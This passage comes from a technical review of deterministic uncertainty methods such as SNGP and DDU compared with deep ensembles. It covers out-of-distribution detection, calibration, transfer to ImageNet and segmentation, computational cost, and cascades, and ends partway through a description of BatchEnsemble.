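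They attribute this to the constraint preserving information whether or not it is useful for the task, and illustrate it with digits whose colours differ from those in the training set. Suppose a network describes each digit by a shape value s and a colour value c, and classifies it by the sign of s + wc. Every training digit has c = 0, so training gives no reason to prefer any value of w. If w happens to be −0.3, a coloured digit with s = 1 and c = 5 gets a score of −0.5 and the wrong label. A network that discards colour gives the same digit a score of 1 and the right label. However, feature density can flag the coloured digit only if the network preserves c, so preserving colour helps detection but can harm classification.

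The trade-off comes partly from the test itself. For the MNIST models, the coloured digits are both a shifted test set, on which the classifier should stay accurate, and one of the OOD datasets, which the uncertainty score should flag. A network could do both, but only if its features retain information about colour.

Most of the protection against collapse came from the residual connections. In toy experiments, a loose coefficient made the constrained network behave much like one with residual connections alone. This fits the mathematics, because the published coefficients of 3 to 7 are too large to guarantee a lower bound on distances. The network can therefore shrink distances, though it may not do so in practice.

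Mukhoti and colleagues reach the same view. Spectral normalization improved their CIFAR-10 Wide-ResNet results by at most 1.8 points. On VGG-16, it changed the AUROC of feature density by less than 0.4 points in either direction. Switching from VGG-16 to the Wide-ResNet, with no spectral normalization in either, added 3.8 to 6.8 points. These two networks differ in more than their residual connections, so Charpentier and colleagues' test, which removes the connections from one architecture, better isolates their effect.

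A reconstruction loss, the safeguard that MIR uses, was less successful. It improved accuracy on the coloured digits but not on more complex data, and in the toy experiments it did not stop the features from collapsing onto a line. MIR's strong correlation in the rotated-digit test was also measured on MNIST, so it may not extend to photographs either.

### Methods that fail to train

Some DUMs don't train well enough for their settings to be compared. One example is DUQ on CIFAR-100, which Postels and colleagues attribute to noisy centroids. A batch of 128 images contains about 13 examples of each CIFAR-10 class on average, but only 1.3 of each CIFAR-100 class. More than a quarter of the CIFAR-100 classes are missing from a typical batch, and the batch averages for the others are about three times as noisy as those for CIFAR-10.

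Mukhoti and colleagues instead say that DUQ's one-vs-all objective did not converge. This objective trains a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, so every CIFAR-100 image is a positive example for one class and a negative example for the other 99. This imbalance and the noise in the centroids both grow with the number of classes, but larger batches would reduce only the noise.

Postels and colleagues had to limit PostNet's feature space to ten dimensions to keep training stable. They blame this limit for PostNet's poor accuracy on CIFAR-100, which was nine points below the softmax baseline's. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* trained PostNet on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so the problem can be overcome.

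Failed training is visible, but DDU only requires training a normal classifier and fitting a density, and both steps run normally even when the density is useless.

### Are ensembles less sensitive?

Neither Postels and colleagues' regularization test nor Charpentier and colleagues' experiments included an ensemble. Mukhoti and colleagues varied the architecture of both DDU and ensembles. The table shows the AUROC of both methods for detecting house numbers, using the better of the ensemble's two scores in each case.

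| Architecture | CIFAR-10 model, DDU | CIFAR-10 model, ensemble | CIFAR-100 model, DDU | CIFAR-100 model, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 97.86 | 97.73 | 87.53 | 79.54 |
| ResNet-50 | 94.77 | 94.75 | 87.34 | 84.24 |
| ResNet-110 | 95.48 | 95.07 | 88.66 | 85.11 |
| DenseNet-121 | 96.21 | 95.78 | 88.44 | 88.36 |
| VGG-16 | 89.62 | 92.80 | 75.99 | 79.62 |

Across the four architectures with shortcut connections, DDU's score varies much less than the ensemble's after training on CIFAR-100, but both vary by about three points after training on CIFAR-10. The ensemble's score tends to be higher when its members score higher. On the CIFAR-100 task, for example, a single softmax network scores 77.42 with the Wide-ResNet and 85.86 with DenseNet-121.

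The result reverses on VGG-16, where DDU scores more than 11 points below its worst result on the other architectures for the CIFAR-100 task, while the ensemble stays within its usual range. DDU thus depends on a particular kind of architecture, whereas an ensemble can use whatever network is available. The same dependence appeared on Dirty-MNIST, where feature density detected clothing with an AUROC of 71.4 on LeNet (an early convolutional network), 89.0 on VGG-16 and 99.9 on the ResNet-18 with spectral normalization.

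The difference between the two papers' results for each method is a rougher measure of sensitivity. The next table compares their results for CIFAR-10 models described as ResNet-50s in both main texts. In both papers, the ensemble's score is mutual information.

| Method | SVHN, Mukhoti and colleagues | SVHN, Postels and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Mukhoti and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Postels and colleagues |
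|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | 93.1 | 84.3 | 83.9 | 76.6 |
| SNGP | 93.2 | 92.5 | 89.3 | 86.1 |
| DDU | 94.8 | 66.3 | 90.0 | 63.8 |
| Ensemble | 94.1 | 93.7 | 89.8 | 75.8 |

SNGP's results are the most consistent, with gaps of 0.7 and 3.2 points. DDU's are the least consistent, with gaps of more than 26 points on both tests. The ensemble's scores are close on house numbers but differ by 14 points on CIFAR-100, where an ensemble of ten scored lower than an ensemble of five.

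An ensemble's results therefore also depend on the optimizer, the data augmentation and the length of training, even though it has no regularization strength, centroids or density model to tune. A fair test would vary these training choices for the ensemble as thoroughly as researchers have varied the settings specific to DUMs, and would report the range of scores as well as the best one.

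## Do the findings carry over to ImageNet, segmentation and text?

Only some of the findings carry over. DDU beat a small ensemble at detecting new classes on ImageNet in its developers' 2021 tests, but in 2024 it came last of 18 methods at detecting mildly corrupted ImageNet images. In 2022 tests on street scenes, the ensembles' lead in error ranking was much smaller than on CIFAR, and SNGP did about as well as the ensembles.

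### New classes on ImageNet

ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training photographs, 26 times as many as CIFAR-10 has. Mukhoti and colleagues trained three architectures on it and used ImageNet-O as the OOD data. The table gives AUROC percentages.

| Architecture | Softmax baseline | DDU | Ensemble of three, predictive entropy | Ensemble of three, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
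| ResNet-50 | 50.65 ± 0.63 | 59.44 ± 0.15 | 51.19 | 55.46 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 50.44 ± 0.25 | 63.15 ± 0.18 | 51.83 | 57.98 |
| VGG-16 | 50.51 ± 0.25 | 51.73 ± 0.21 | 51.89 | 56.56 |

On ImageNet, DDU beats the ensemble's better score by four to five points on the two residual networks but trails it by nearly five on VGG-16, which has no residual connections. DDU therefore depends on residual connections on ImageNet, as it does on CIFAR.

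However, all the scores are low. With the Wide-ResNet, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of familiar images would catch about 12% of unfamiliar images with DDU and 9% with the ensemble, assuming uncertainty is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of image.

The low scores largely result from how ImageNet-O was made. Its creators collected photographs of things outside the 1,000 classes and kept those that a ResNet-50 had labelled with high confidence. This removed the images that a softmax baseline would have caught, so the baseline performs at chance. An ensemble's predictive entropy also depends on its members' confidence, and scores at most 1.4 points above the baseline. Mutual information depends on disagreement among the members and scores four to six points higher than predictive entropy, whereas on CIFAR neither was better overall.

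DDU beat a smaller ensemble than usual, on a dataset filtered to make confidence-based scores fail. Its lead might shrink or disappear on an unfiltered sample of new classes.

On familiar ImageNet images, the ensembles were about one percentage point more accurate than the single networks but no better calibrated. With the ResNet-50, for instance, the ECE was 2.08% for the single network and 2.07% for the ensemble.

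### Corrupted images on ImageNet

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* mixes clean ImageNet images with an equal number of corrupted ones. The corrupted images come from ImageNet-C and cover every corruption type at severity level 2 of 5.

DDU had the lowest AUROC, 0.675. Only the Mahalanobis detector, which was tuned on the same corruptions, beat the shallow ensemble, the best of the methods that produce several predictions per input. The paper gives no values for SNGP or the deep ensemble, but both scored above DDU and no higher than the shallow ensemble.

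Every method improved as the corruption became more severe. From the third severity level on, the shallow and deep ensembles were the two best methods, ahead of the Mahalanobis detector and all the DUMs. On far OOD data for CIFAR, by contrast, DDU at least matched the ensemble. The benchmark's choice of the best of fourteen scores favours the ensemble here, though its members' shared starting weights probably reduced its performance.

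DDU ranked first on ImageNet-O and last on the corrupted images, even though its AUROC was higher on the latter. The corrupted images were easier to detect, which raised the other methods' AUROC much more than DDU's.

### Why did DDU do so differently?

The ImageNet-O photographs are sharp but show things the classifier has never learned, while the blurred photographs show familiar classes, such as beagles. A classifier that has learned to recognize blurred beagles probably gives them much the same features as sharp ones, which helps accuracy but leaves little difference for feature density to detect.

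DDU does not always perform poorly on corrupted images, though. In tests by Mukhoti and colleagues, it detected corrupted CIFAR-10 images better than DUQ and SNGP did. Either ImageNet's larger size or the way the ImageNet networks were trained must also affect DDU's performance.

Training is a plausible cause, because *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* fine-tuned its ImageNet networks from published weights. Those weights probably came from ordinary training, in which case spectral normalization was added only after the network had learned which information to discard. The constraint limits how much later layers can stretch distances, but it can't recover the discarded information, which the network would have to relearn during fine-tuning. DDU's developers recommend using spectral normalization throughout training, along with their changes to the backbone.

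ImageNet may also have too few images per class for DDU. DDU fits a Gaussian with its own covariance matrix to each class, and a covariance matrix estimated from n images can describe variation in at most n − 1 directions. ImageNet has at most 1,300 training images per class, but a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. Each Gaussian therefore has zero variance in at least 749 directions, and DDU has to add a small constant to the variances before it can compute a density. The score may then depend heavily on that constant.

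This can't be the whole explanation, because DDU has worked elsewhere despite the same shortage. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, yet the developers' ResNet-50 still detected house numbers well after training on it. Their ImageNet networks also had too few images per class. Training DDU from scratch on ImageNet, then testing it on both new classes and corruptions, would show how much of the difference comes from training.

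SNGP may have a different problem on large datasets, the shrinking variance that DUE's developers object to. When the benchmark's training set grew from 10% of CIFAR-10 to all of it, SNGP's average mutual information on test images fell from 0.016 to less than 0.001, while the deep ensemble's fell from 0.161 to 0.037.

Uncertainty about familiar images should fall as the training set grows, so this result alone doesn't prove a fault. But a Gaussian process layer with almost no variance is close to an ordinary output layer, and the variance may shrink further on ImageNet, which is much larger than CIFAR-10. This fits SNGP's results on clean ImageNet images, where it was no better than the softmax baseline at choosing when to abstain. Fitting the kernel amplitude on held-out data, as SNGP's developers did in 2022, might restore some of the variance.

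### Errors and calibration under ImageNet-C

Corruption worsened error ranking much less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Accuracy dropped by a similar amount on both datasets, so more damaging corruptions on CIFAR-10 can't explain the difference.

Postels and colleagues also found that PostNet ranked errors worse than an ensemble on corrupted CIFAR images, but that PostNet and the evidential method EDL ranked them best at every corruption severity on ImageNet-C.

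*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* found a similar reversal when it scored each method's predicted probability of being correct with a logarithmic rule, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. EDL did best on ImageNet, both on clean images and at all five corruption severities. On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble did best on clean images and at all but one severity.

Calibration also degraded less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. At the mildest severity, the ECE of most methods changed little, and EDL and the shallow ensemble were better calibrated than on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the ECE of the shallow ensemble and the softmax baseline got much worse at the same severity.

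As with IsoMax+ on CIFAR-10, EDL's ECE may have improved under corruption only because the model was underconfident to begin with.

The result may not extend to more severe corruptions. In the 2019 ImageNet tests by Ovadia and colleagues, the ensemble was much better calibrated than the softmax baseline under severe corruption, so this calibration advantage does carry over to ImageNet, at least against an ordinary network. Those tests didn't include a DUM, so we can't tell whether SNGP would match the ensemble there as it did on CIFAR.

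### How well do rankings transfer?

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* also measured how well CIFAR-10 results predict ImageNet results. It ranked every combination of method and score on each dataset, then computed the rank correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same on both datasets, and 0 means there is no relation. The table shows eight of the thirteen measures.

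| Measure | Rank correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
|---|---|
| ECE | 0.610 |
| rAULC | 0.575 |
| AUAC | 0.531 |
| Correctness AUROC | 0.515 |
| E-AURC | 0.424 |
| OOD AUROC | 0.368 |
| Accuracy | 0.220 |
| Correlation with annotators' disagreement | 0.084 |

The other five correlations lie between 0.164 and 0.486, so nine of the thirteen are below 0.5. The best method also differed between the datasets on nine of the thirteen measures. The paper concludes that CIFAR-10 results should not be used to estimate performance on ImageNet, and recommends testing methods on data from the intended application before making basic design choices.

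Random error can produce a low correlation between datasets even if the methods' true merits are the same on both. If half of the variation in measured scores on each dataset is random error, the expected correlation is only 0.5. Random error probably explains much of the instability on tasks such as abstention, where most methods score so close together that small errors can change their order.

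Chance is a weaker explanation for the low correlation in OOD detection (0.368), because the methods differ greatly on ImageNet. The correlation is even lower, at 0.220, for accuracy, which isn't a measure of uncertainty. The benchmark changed the architecture and training procedure along with the dataset, so some methods may have suited one procedure better.

Most direct comparisons between DUMs and ensembles use CIFAR, so this result makes them a much less reliable guide to larger problems. It weakens the case for ensembles and for DUMs equally, although an ensemble's higher accuracy is less likely to depend on the dataset than a narrow lead in OOD detection.

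### Uncertainty for every pixel

For their segmentation tests, Postels and colleagues treat each pixel as a separate classification problem and adapt SNGP, DDU and MIR to it.

The segmentation network computes a grid of feature vectors, turns each vector into class scores with a shared linear layer, and enlarges the map of scores to the size of the image. SNGP replaces the linear layer with a Gaussian process whose parameters are the same at every position. Each position then has its own prediction and uncertainty, though the method still needs only one pass through the network.

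For DDU and MIR, they fit a mixture of Gaussians to the feature vectors from all positions together, assuming that a car's features look the same anywhere in the image. They compute a log-likelihood at each position of the grid and interpolate between positions to get a value for every pixel. For MIR, the appendix adds that they drew 100,000 feature vectors at random from the training images and reduced each from 1,024 numbers to 32 before fitting the mixture.

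The table gives results for corrupted photographs of streets (Cityscapes-C) and for simulated streets with low sun or rain (CARLA-C). The mean intersection over union (mIoU) measures segmentation quality on clean images. For each class, it divides the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region by the number in either, then averages over the classes. AUROC and rAULC measure how well the uncertainty estimates rank errors over all levels of shift.

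| Method | Cityscapes mIoU | Cityscapes-C AUROC | Cityscapes-C rAULC | CARLA mIoU | CARLA-C AUROC | CARLA-C rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.503 | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.422 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| MC dropout | 0.506 | 0.846 | 0.785 | 0.410 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Ensemble | 0.525 | 0.835 | 0.751 | 0.428 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| SNGP | 0.519 | 0.833 | 0.759 | 0.424 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| DDU | 0.505 | 0.731 | 0.542 | 0.408 | 0.467 | −0.038 |
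| MIR | 0.504 | 0.729 | 0.564 | 0.412 | 0.744 | 0.619 |

Postels and colleagues write that SNGP is the only DUM that consistently outperforms the softmax baseline. SNGP leads on Cityscapes-C by 0.018 in AUROC and 0.022 in rAULC, but on CARLA-C the baseline leads by 0.001 and 0.005 on the same measures. The CARLA-C gaps are too small to show that SNGP is worse, but they contradict the claim that it is consistently better.

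Their statement that ensembles did best on CARLA-C is also only partly right, because the ensemble has the highest AUROC but the softmax baseline has the highest rAULC. The table doesn't give the spread across runs, and the main text reports five runs while the appendix reports three. It is safest to treat the ensemble, SNGP and the baseline as tied on CARLA-C.

The ensemble beat the softmax baseline by much less in segmentation than on CIFAR. Its AUROC was 0.068 higher on CIFAR-10-C, but only 0.020 higher on Cityscapes-C and 0.009 higher on CARLA-C. SNGP, which ranked errors worse than the ensemble on CIFAR, was within 0.01 of it on every measure here. MC dropout was the best method on Cityscapes-C but fell below the baseline on CARLA-C.

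Scoring the ensemble by mutual information may again have lowered its results, because many segmentation errors occur along object borders, where the correct class is ambiguous. Predictive entropy might have given the ensemble a clearer lead.

### Density at the edges of objects

DDU and MIR do much worse than the softmax baseline on both datasets, partly because density doesn't mark object borders as uncertain. Suppose two neighbouring grid positions lie on a road and a car, with class scores of (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their features are equally typical, and each has a softmax entropy of 0.09. A pixel halfway between them gets the interpolated scores (2, 2), which raise its entropy to the maximum of 0.69, so the softmax baseline marks the border as uncertain. The pixel's interpolated density is the same as at either position, so it gives no sign of the border.

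SNGP's score does respond to the border. For K classes, the Dempster–Shafer metric is

$$\frac{K}{K + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(\text{logit}_k)}.$$

In this example it is 0.03 at each grid position and 0.12 halfway between positions. The same difference between typical and ambiguous inputs explains DDU's poor error ranking on classification tasks, but it matters more in segmentation because every object has a border.

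DDU does slightly worse than chance on CARLA-C, with an AUROC of 0.467, and borders can't explain this. The test uses 36 sun heights, 21 of them between 15 degrees above the horizon and five degrees below it. Dark scenes should contain many of the errors, so a score that only measured darkness would probably beat chance. DDU apparently did not assign these scenes low density.

It may even have scored them as unusually familiar. When a Gaussian has many dimensions, almost no training examples lie near its centre. With 32 independent features, the log-density of training examples averages 16 below the peak, with a standard deviation of 4. If a dark, low-contrast scene halves every feature's distance from the centre, the average is only 4 below the peak. The dark pixels then score three standard deviations higher than the average training pixel, so they look more familiar.

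This explanation is a guess, and MIR's result is some evidence against it, because MIR also uses a mixture of Gaussians but has an AUROC of 0.744 on CARLA-C. Perhaps its reconstruction loss keeps information about brightness in the features, which would make the density sensitive to darkness.

The team's example images show another failure at the lowest sun height, where all the networks shown label nearly the whole sky as buildings. The softmax network is the most confident in this mistake, while MC dropout, SNGP and MIR give it higher uncertainty. In the pooled figures, the softmax baseline does as well as SNGP and much better than MIR, but those figures include many easier scenes. One example can't outweigh them, but it suggests that the baseline's good average may hide overconfidence in the hardest conditions.

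DDU segments clean images about as well as the baseline, so a user could not have predicted its poor error ranking from how well it segments. Postels and colleagues therefore reject the idea that DUMs don't scale to realistic tasks. They also cite earlier work in which density methods detected unfamiliar objects in street scenes well. If those results hold, the pattern of good OOD detection and poor error ranking carries over from CIFAR to segmentation.

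### Text, regression and natural shifts

Text classifiers face a similar problem when a request falls outside the categories they were trained on. An assistant trained to check bank balances and block lost cards, for example, should flag a request for a recipe as out of scope. SNGP's developers tested their method on requests to a conversational assistant and presented the result as evidence that it is useful beyond images. Neither Postels and colleagues nor *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* tested any method on text.

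Language models such as BERT, which is pretrained on large amounts of text, have residual connections, so spectral normalization can be applied to them. It is less clear which distances the network should preserve. "Block my card" and "unblock my card" differ by one short prefix but mean opposite things, while "my card is gone, please stop it" shares few words with the first request and means the same. A network that kept distances between the words themselves would preserve the wrong information. Pretraining probably helps, since it places sentences with similar meanings near one another, but it would help the members of an ensemble too.

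Postels and colleagues list SNGP, DUQ, DCU and PostNet as limited to classification by design, while DDU and MIR can in principle be used for any task because they only need a density over features. The limit is less strict than this suggests, since a Gaussian process can also predict a continuous quantity, such as a distance or a dose. The error-ranking measures in these comparisons require each prediction to be either right or wrong, so a regression test would have to use the size of the error instead. Neither of the two independent comparisons includes a regression test.

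Studies of natural shifts have tested DUMs and ensembles separately. Roschewitz and colleagues (2025) tested ensembles on medical and wildlife images, and Charpentier and colleagues (2023) tested DUMs on tissue slides. The CARLA-C tests compare the two approaches directly, but they use simulated streets, so they are weak evidence about images from real cameras.

A hospital or car maker choosing between SNGP and an ensemble would therefore need to test both on its own data. The test should include a plain softmax network, which matched them on CARLA-C.

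## What does an ensemble's extra computation buy?

A five-network ensemble takes about four times as long to run as SNGP and a little more than twice as long to train. Its main advantages are higher accuracy, which DUMs do not aim to provide, and a better ranking of predictions by how likely they are to be wrong on corrupted CIFAR images. A larger single network can sometimes match the ensemble's accuracy and the quality of its probabilities, and several designs that need less computation try to keep part of the benefit.

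### Running time, training time and memory

Postels and colleagues timed their CIFAR-10 networks, all with a ResNet-50 backbone, on a single V100 graphics card. Their table has no row for ensembles, so the last row below shows the softmax network's times multiplied by five, as if the five members ran one after another. The two columns on the right show these ensemble times divided by each method's times.

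| Method | Training, ms per image | Running, ms per image | Ensemble's training time relative to method | Ensemble's running time relative to method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 1.14 | 0.36 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| DUQ | 3.68 | 0.35 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| SNGP | 2.47 | 0.44 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| DDU | 2.26 | 0.49 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| MIR | 1.34 | 0.55 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| MC dropout, ten passes | 1.13 | 5.17 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
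| Five softmax networks (arithmetic) | 5.70 | 1.80 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

DUQ, SNGP and DDU save more computation over an ensemble when running than when training, because their safeguards against feature collapse add most of their computation during training. DUQ's gradient penalty roughly doubles the computation in the backward pass because it requires differentiating through a gradient. Spectral normalization has to re-estimate each layer's largest singular value as the weights change, which happens only during training. MIR is the exception because it adds about 0.2 ms per image to both training and running time, and this is a much larger share of the running time, which is shorter.

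In theory, spectral normalization adds little computation. Postels and colleagues estimate that it is equivalent to passing one extra image through the layers for each batch, which is less than 1% for a batch of 128. Yet SNGP and DDU take about twice as long to train as the baseline. The extra time may come from many small operations that use a graphics card inefficiently. If so, better code would save more time relative to an ensemble.

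Tuning SNGP can cancel its saving in training time. The same team's appendix lists eleven spectral-normalization coefficients to try. Training SNGP once with each would take about 27 ms per image in total, almost five times as long as training the five softmax networks. An ordinary ensemble has no such coefficient, and one can tune its other settings on a single member.

Parallel hardware shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the total computation. Ensemble members don't depend on one another, so five cards can run them at the same time, and each image then takes about 0.36 ms plus the time for averaging. That is slightly faster than SNGP on one card. But five cards each running a copy of SNGP could process about 11 images per millisecond, compared with about 3 for the ensemble.

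An ensemble of five also stores five sets of weights. A ResNet-50 has 25.5 million weights of four bytes each, so the ensemble takes about 510 MB instead of 102 MB. Most DUMs add little to the single network's memory, but DDU can be an exception. It stores a covariance matrix for every class, and with 2,048 features each matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. Ten classes need 21 million numbers, nearly as many as the network has weights. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet need 2.1 billion numbers, or 8.4 GB, about 82 times the memory of one ResNet-50.

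The timing table doesn't show this overhead because the DDU network there had only 100 features. Using a single covariance matrix for all classes, as the Mahalanobis detector does, would remove most of the overhead but also change the score.

### Higher accuracy and better probabilities

The CIFAR tests by Mukhoti and colleagues give the clearest accuracy figures because they average over 25 runs. All the networks are Wide-ResNet-28-10s, and all figures are percentages.

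| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 95.98 | 0.85 | 80.26 | 4.62 |
| DUQ | 94.60 | 1.55 | – | – |
| SNGP | 96.04 | 1.80 | 80.00 | 4.33 |
| DDU | 95.97 | 0.85 | 80.98 | 4.10 |
| Ensemble of five | 96.59 | 0.76 | 82.79 | 3.32 |

On CIFAR-100, the ensemble classifies 82.79% of the test images correctly and DDU 80.98%. This gap is many times the spreads of 0.10 and 0.06 points. The ensemble makes 181 fewer mistakes on 10,000 images, which is about one in ten of DDU's errors. On CIFAR-10, the gap is only 0.62 points, but the ensemble still makes 15% fewer errors than DDU. DUMs aim to estimate uncertainty without losing accuracy. SNGP and DDU do so, while DUQ loses 1.4 points on CIFAR-10.

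Averaging predictions helps because networks trained from different random starts make partly different mistakes. Suppose there are two classes and three networks give the true class probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The third network predicts the wrong class, but the average of 0.6 gives the right one. The networks' Brier scores are 0.02, 0.32 and 0.98, with a mean of 0.44, while the averaged prediction has a Brier score of 0.32.

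The Brier score of the averaged prediction is never worse than the members' mean score, because the score is a convex function of the probabilities. The exact gain is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} B(p_m, y) - B(\bar p, y) = \sum_{c}\mathrm{Var}_m\big[p_m(c \mid x)\big],$$

where B is the Brier score and the right-hand side is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. In the example, the variance is 0.06 for each class, which adds up to the gain of 0.12. The negative log-likelihood has a similar guarantee, though without such a simple formula for the gain.

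Accuracy has no such guarantee. If the three networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, two of them are right, but the average of 0.40 is wrong. Even for the Brier score, the ensemble is only guaranteed to do at least as well as its members do on average, so the best member could still beat it.

Mistakes that the members share limit the gain in accuracy. In a two-class problem, five networks that are each independently wrong 20% of the time would reach a wrong majority only 5.8% of the time. On CIFAR-100, the softmax networks are wrong about 20% of the time, and the ensemble is still wrong 17% of the time. Most of their mistakes must therefore be shared by several members, and averaging can't remove those.

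### Would one larger network do as well?

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue that a larger single network can provide the same benefits. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one wider network, a WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a second test set collected by following the original procedure.

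The ensemble and the wider network also helped on largely the same images. For each image, Abe and colleagues measured how much each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about what one would expect from two ensembles of equal quality. An ensemble of VGG-11 networks gave a similar result.

They also question whether disagreement between members adds information about unfamiliar data. They measure a prediction's uncertainty as one minus the sum of its squared probabilities. With this definition, the ensemble's uncertainty is the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance in the formula above. In the example with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.36 + 0.12, or 0.48.

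As expected, the variance was higher on shifted images than on familiar ones. But the difference almost disappeared among images on which the members were equally uncertain on average. The members disagreed more on shifted images because each was less certain there. This fits the strong correlation that *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* found between mutual information and the members' average entropy.

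Ensembles were also no more accurate on shifted images than a single network with the same accuracy on familiar images would be. Among single networks, accuracy on familiar images closely predicts accuracy on shifted ones, so a model with extra robustness would lie above the line fitted to their results. Abe and colleagues drew on 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks, and trained further networks to form ensembles. The ensembles were more accurate under shift, but they fell on the same line as the single networks. Results for the Brier score and negative log-likelihood were similar.

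ECE is harder to judge this way, because a single network's ECE on familiar images hardly predicts its ECE on shifted ones. On a related measure based on squared calibration errors, ensembles again did no better on shifted images than single networks that were equally well calibrated on familiar ones.

The argument applies only if someone first trains a single network as good as the ensemble. In the 2019 tests by Ovadia and colleagues, doubling the number of filters did not improve single networks under medium or heavy corruption. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that matching an ensemble is not always straightforward, and still describe ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network.

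A single network that matches the ensemble may also need more computation than the ensemble does. If the wide network has four times as many channels in every layer as a ResNet-18, as its name suggests, its convolutional layers have about 16 times as many weights, or four times as many as the four-member ensemble. The comparison shows that a single network can match an ensemble's predictions, but not that it can do so with less computation.

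Their shifted images all belong to classes the networks were trained on, so the results provide little evidence about detecting new classes. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (Xia and Bouganis, 2023) included new classes when comparing ensembles of two networks with larger single networks on ImageNet-scale data. Ensembling improved results on such data more reliably than enlarging the network did. Ensembles were also more efficient at high levels of computation, but not at low ones. This is the best evidence here against replacing every ensemble with a larger network, although it covers only convolutional networks.

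The objection also applies to comparisons of ensembles with DUMs. The main comparisons give both the same backbone, so the ensemble uses several times as much computation. In the time it takes to run five softmax networks, one could run SNGP on a network that needs about four times as much computation. Charpentier and colleagues found that larger backbones usually improve DUMs, so part of the ensemble's lead in accuracy might disappear. Testing this would require a comparison with equal computation.

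### Ensembles of SNGP models

Liu and colleagues present SNGP as a building block for ensembles as well as a replacement for them, because it is meant to correct high confidence far from the training data, which averaging can't remove when every member has it.

The 2022 calibration results from Liu and colleagues let us compare the gains with the extra computation. The table converts the negative log-likelihoods on corrupted images into the geometric mean probability of the true label, where higher is better. The computation figures are calculated from the ResNet-50 timings above, with the softmax baseline as 1, assuming that the ensemble of SNGPs also has ten members. They are only a rough guide because the calibration results come from Wide-ResNet-28-10 networks.

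| Method | Training cost | Running cost | Probability of true label, corrupted CIFAR-10 | Probability of true label, corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 1.0 | 1.0 | 35.3% | 7.0% |
| SNGP | 2.2 | 1.2 | 47.5% | 14.7% |
| Ensemble of ten | 10.0 | 10.0 | 46.4% | 12.5% |
| Ensemble of ten SNGPs | 21.7 | 12.2 | 55.4% | 17.3% |

On corrupted images, a single SNGP improves at least as much as the plain ensemble and takes about an eighth of the computation to run. On clean CIFAR-100 images, the plain ensemble does better, at 51.0% against 46.7%, because it is more accurate. The ensemble of SNGPs does best on both, with 53.0% on the clean images.

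Replacing an ensemble's members with SNGPs adds only about a fifth to the computation needed to run it but more than doubles the computation needed to train it. The benefit on corrupted images is large, at nine percentage points on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-100. However, some of this benefit may come from SNGP's fitted kernel amplitude, and only SNGP's developers have reported these results.

### Calling further members only when needed

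A cascade saves computation by running the ensemble's members in sequence and stopping early on most inputs. In the usual version, the cascade returns the first network's prediction if its uncertainty is below a threshold, and otherwise runs the next network too. This works well for accuracy because the extra computation goes to the inputs that are hard for the first network.

Xia and Bouganis found that running a second network on every high-uncertainty input wastes computation when the goal is abstention. Suppose a model abstains on every input with an uncertainty above 0.30. If the first network gives an input an uncertainty of 0.95, a second network is unlikely to bring the average below 0.30, but it could easily move an input at 0.28 or 0.32 across the threshold. Xia and Bouganis therefore run the second network only when the first network's uncertainty falls within a window around the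 threshold.

If the window covers the 15% of inputs on each side of the threshold, 70% of inputs need only one network. A two-member cascade then runs an average of 1.3 networks per input instead of 2. If a five-member ensemble ran its other four members on the remaining 30%, the average would be 2.2 instead of 5.

Xia and Bouganis trained two families of efficient image classifiers on ImageNet, in five sizes each, and paired networks of the same size. They measured the share of images a model can answer while getting at most 5% of its answers wrong. A cascade of two EfficientNet-B2 networks reached about the same share as a single, larger EfficientNet-B4, using less than 30% as many arithmetic operations.

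The saving applies only near the chosen threshold. Further away, the uncertainties come from the first network alone, so the cascade behaves like a single model. Measures that average over all thresholds, such as AUAC, are therefore unsuitable for a cascade with a fixed window. A user who changes the threshold also has to move the window.

Cascades reduce the average computation per input, but they don't reduce training computation, memory or the longest delay. The longest delay matters for a system that must always respond within a fixed time. Because the window is set on familiar data, a shift in the data could push more inputs into it and increase the average computation.

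A more serious limitation is that the first network's confidence determines which inputs the other members process. If it is very confident about an unfamiliar image, that image falls outside the window and the other members are not run on it, even if their predictions would have differed. An SNGP model might be a better first stage than a softmax network, since it is less likely to be confident far from the training data. By the timings above, running SNGP on every input and five softmax networks on 30% of them would take about 0.98 ms per image, compared with 1.80 ms for the full ensemble.

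### Does BatchEnsemble behave like an ensemble?

BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba introduced in 2020, tries to fit an ensemble into one network. All members share a weight matrix W in each layer, and member i has two short vectors of its own, $r_i$ and $s_i$. Its weights are

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^{\top},$$

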